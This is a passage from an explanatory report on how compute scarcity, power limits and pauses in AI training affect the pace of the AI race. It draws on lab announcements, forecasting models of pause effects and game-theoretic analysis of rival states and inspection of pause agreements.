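When chips are scarce, they go to the buyers with the most money or the best connections. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then spend much of the money renting the same companies' computers. A cloud company that owns part of a developer has a reason to supply it before a startup it hasn't invested in. A shortage therefore probably protects today's leaders and limits the number of competitors.

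At the leading AI companies, a surge in customers takes chips away from research, as in Amodei's model. OpenAI called compute "a product constraint" in its memo. Rivals also rent compute to one another, as SpaceX does to Anthropic, which leaves the renter dependent on a competitor.

A shortage of power in one country can send projects to another. The United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with OpenAI among its first customers. Power was only one reason for the project, since the Emirates also offered money and wanted American chips. It is hard to tell how many projects have left the United States for lack of power, because developers rarely disclose the sites they rejected. Customers can move more easily than data centers, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* warns that AI companies that build too little may lose users and ground to competitors,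 including Chinese firms. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, told Shontell that 70 percent of its use comes from outside China.

### How existing capacity affects a pause

A company that stops training still has to pay for its chips. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute in the year that began in October 2026, or about $1.4 billion a week. If it turned everything off for six weeks, it would waste more than $8 billion.

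In November 2026 Anthropic took a much cheaper step and delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Because other research continued, few of the machines would have needed to stand idle.

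The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modeled the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over a competitor but hardly change when the industry as a whole reaches dangerous capabilities.

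Pauses achieve little partly because compute keeps growing. In Gan's model of competing labs, stopping all capability research for six weeks at the start delays the end of the race by about 15 days, because the labs restart with more chips than they had before. A one-year pause delays it by about five months. The faster companies add capacity, the less a pause of a given length delays the end.

Limiting how companies use their capacity can delay AI progress more, without leaving machines idle. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that applying this wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would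 delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

The AI Futures Project also favors a limit on the compute that companies spend on AI research. Gan's results suggest that such a limit would have to be severe to have much effect. Halving the research share lengthens the 18 months only to 22. Under the rule that would be best for all the labs together, the period is 69 months, which by the model's formula requires cutting research from 50 percent of compute to less than 0.1 percent.

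### Rival states

Governments face the same choice as the two companies, but building also risks a disaster. Suppose this risk has an expected cost of $30 billion to each side, whether one side builds or both do. If its rival builds, a government expects to lose $10 billion by building now and $20 billion by waiting, so building now is still the better choice. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that raising the cost of a shared catastrophe would not stop a race already under way.

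The conclusion depends on the rival racing whatever the other side does. If the rival waits, building now yields $20 billion and waiting yields $25 billion, so waiting is the better choice. Tan acknowledges that other researchers have found cooperation to be stable when they model the decision before the race begins. To cooperate, each side needs some way to check that the other is waiting.

Computing capacity determines how much time each side has to react if the other cheats on an agreement to pause AI research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If both sides pause research but keep adding chips, compute grows sixteenfold in two years, and the follower could then catch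 up in secret in 5.7 months. A follower that already had as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months at the start of the pause.

The shorter the reaction time, the more inspection an agreement needs. In the model, the cost of inspection exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it means that no agreement works. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than either figure. These numbers also come from an invented scenario, but the mechanism is relevant to anyone ordering power plants or chips, because construction that continues during a pause makes the pause harder to keep. Freezing new capacity as well would preserve the reaction time but leave campuses half-built and chip factories idle.

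A country can't secure its lead just by building more, because part of what it learns reaches its rival. Amodei wants the United States to keep its limits on chip exports to China while it seeks cooperation on safety. The limits would restrict China's compute and so leave more time to respond.

### Whether caution in building slows the race

The best evidence that slower compute growth would slow AI progress comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Time horizons had grown steadily along with compute, and in the paper's model, halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. Under OpenAI's spending plans at the time, this relationship would delay a month-long time horizon from 2029 to 2033.

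The researchers checked one part of the model against two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same methods. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests. They call this evidence limited.

Their forecast assumes that compute is the only limit on new research ideas. In Gan's model of competing labs, better AI speeds up research, so capability can grow quickly on fewer chips. Halving compute growth in that model extends the 18 months to only about 22.5, while in the model by Whitfill and colleagues it doubles the time needed to reach a given capability. How much caution slows the race therefore depends on how far AI can replace experiments that need a lot of computing, which is still disputed.

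Scarcity could intensify the race by giving companies a stronger incentive to be first. In the two-company example, suppose a shortage delays the second builder so long that the first keeps 80 percent of a strong market instead of 70. Being first is then worth $60 billion more than being second, up from $40 billion. If chips are plentiful and the first builder keeps only 55 percent, the difference falls to $10 billion.

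Rising rental prices and long purchase commitments fit this argument, but they show only that companies are hurrying to secure chips, not that companies train or release models with less care as a result. The two effects may also happen in sequence. A shortage in 2026 could limit research at first but prompt larger orders, which would speed research up when the new capacity arrives in 2028 or later.

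A single utility has almost no influence over the AI race. A 1 GW campus is about 1.4 percent of the 71 GW that BloombergNEF expects the United States to add between the end of 2025 and 2030, and a developer that one utility turns away can apply to another. Gan found the same problem among AI companies, where one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.
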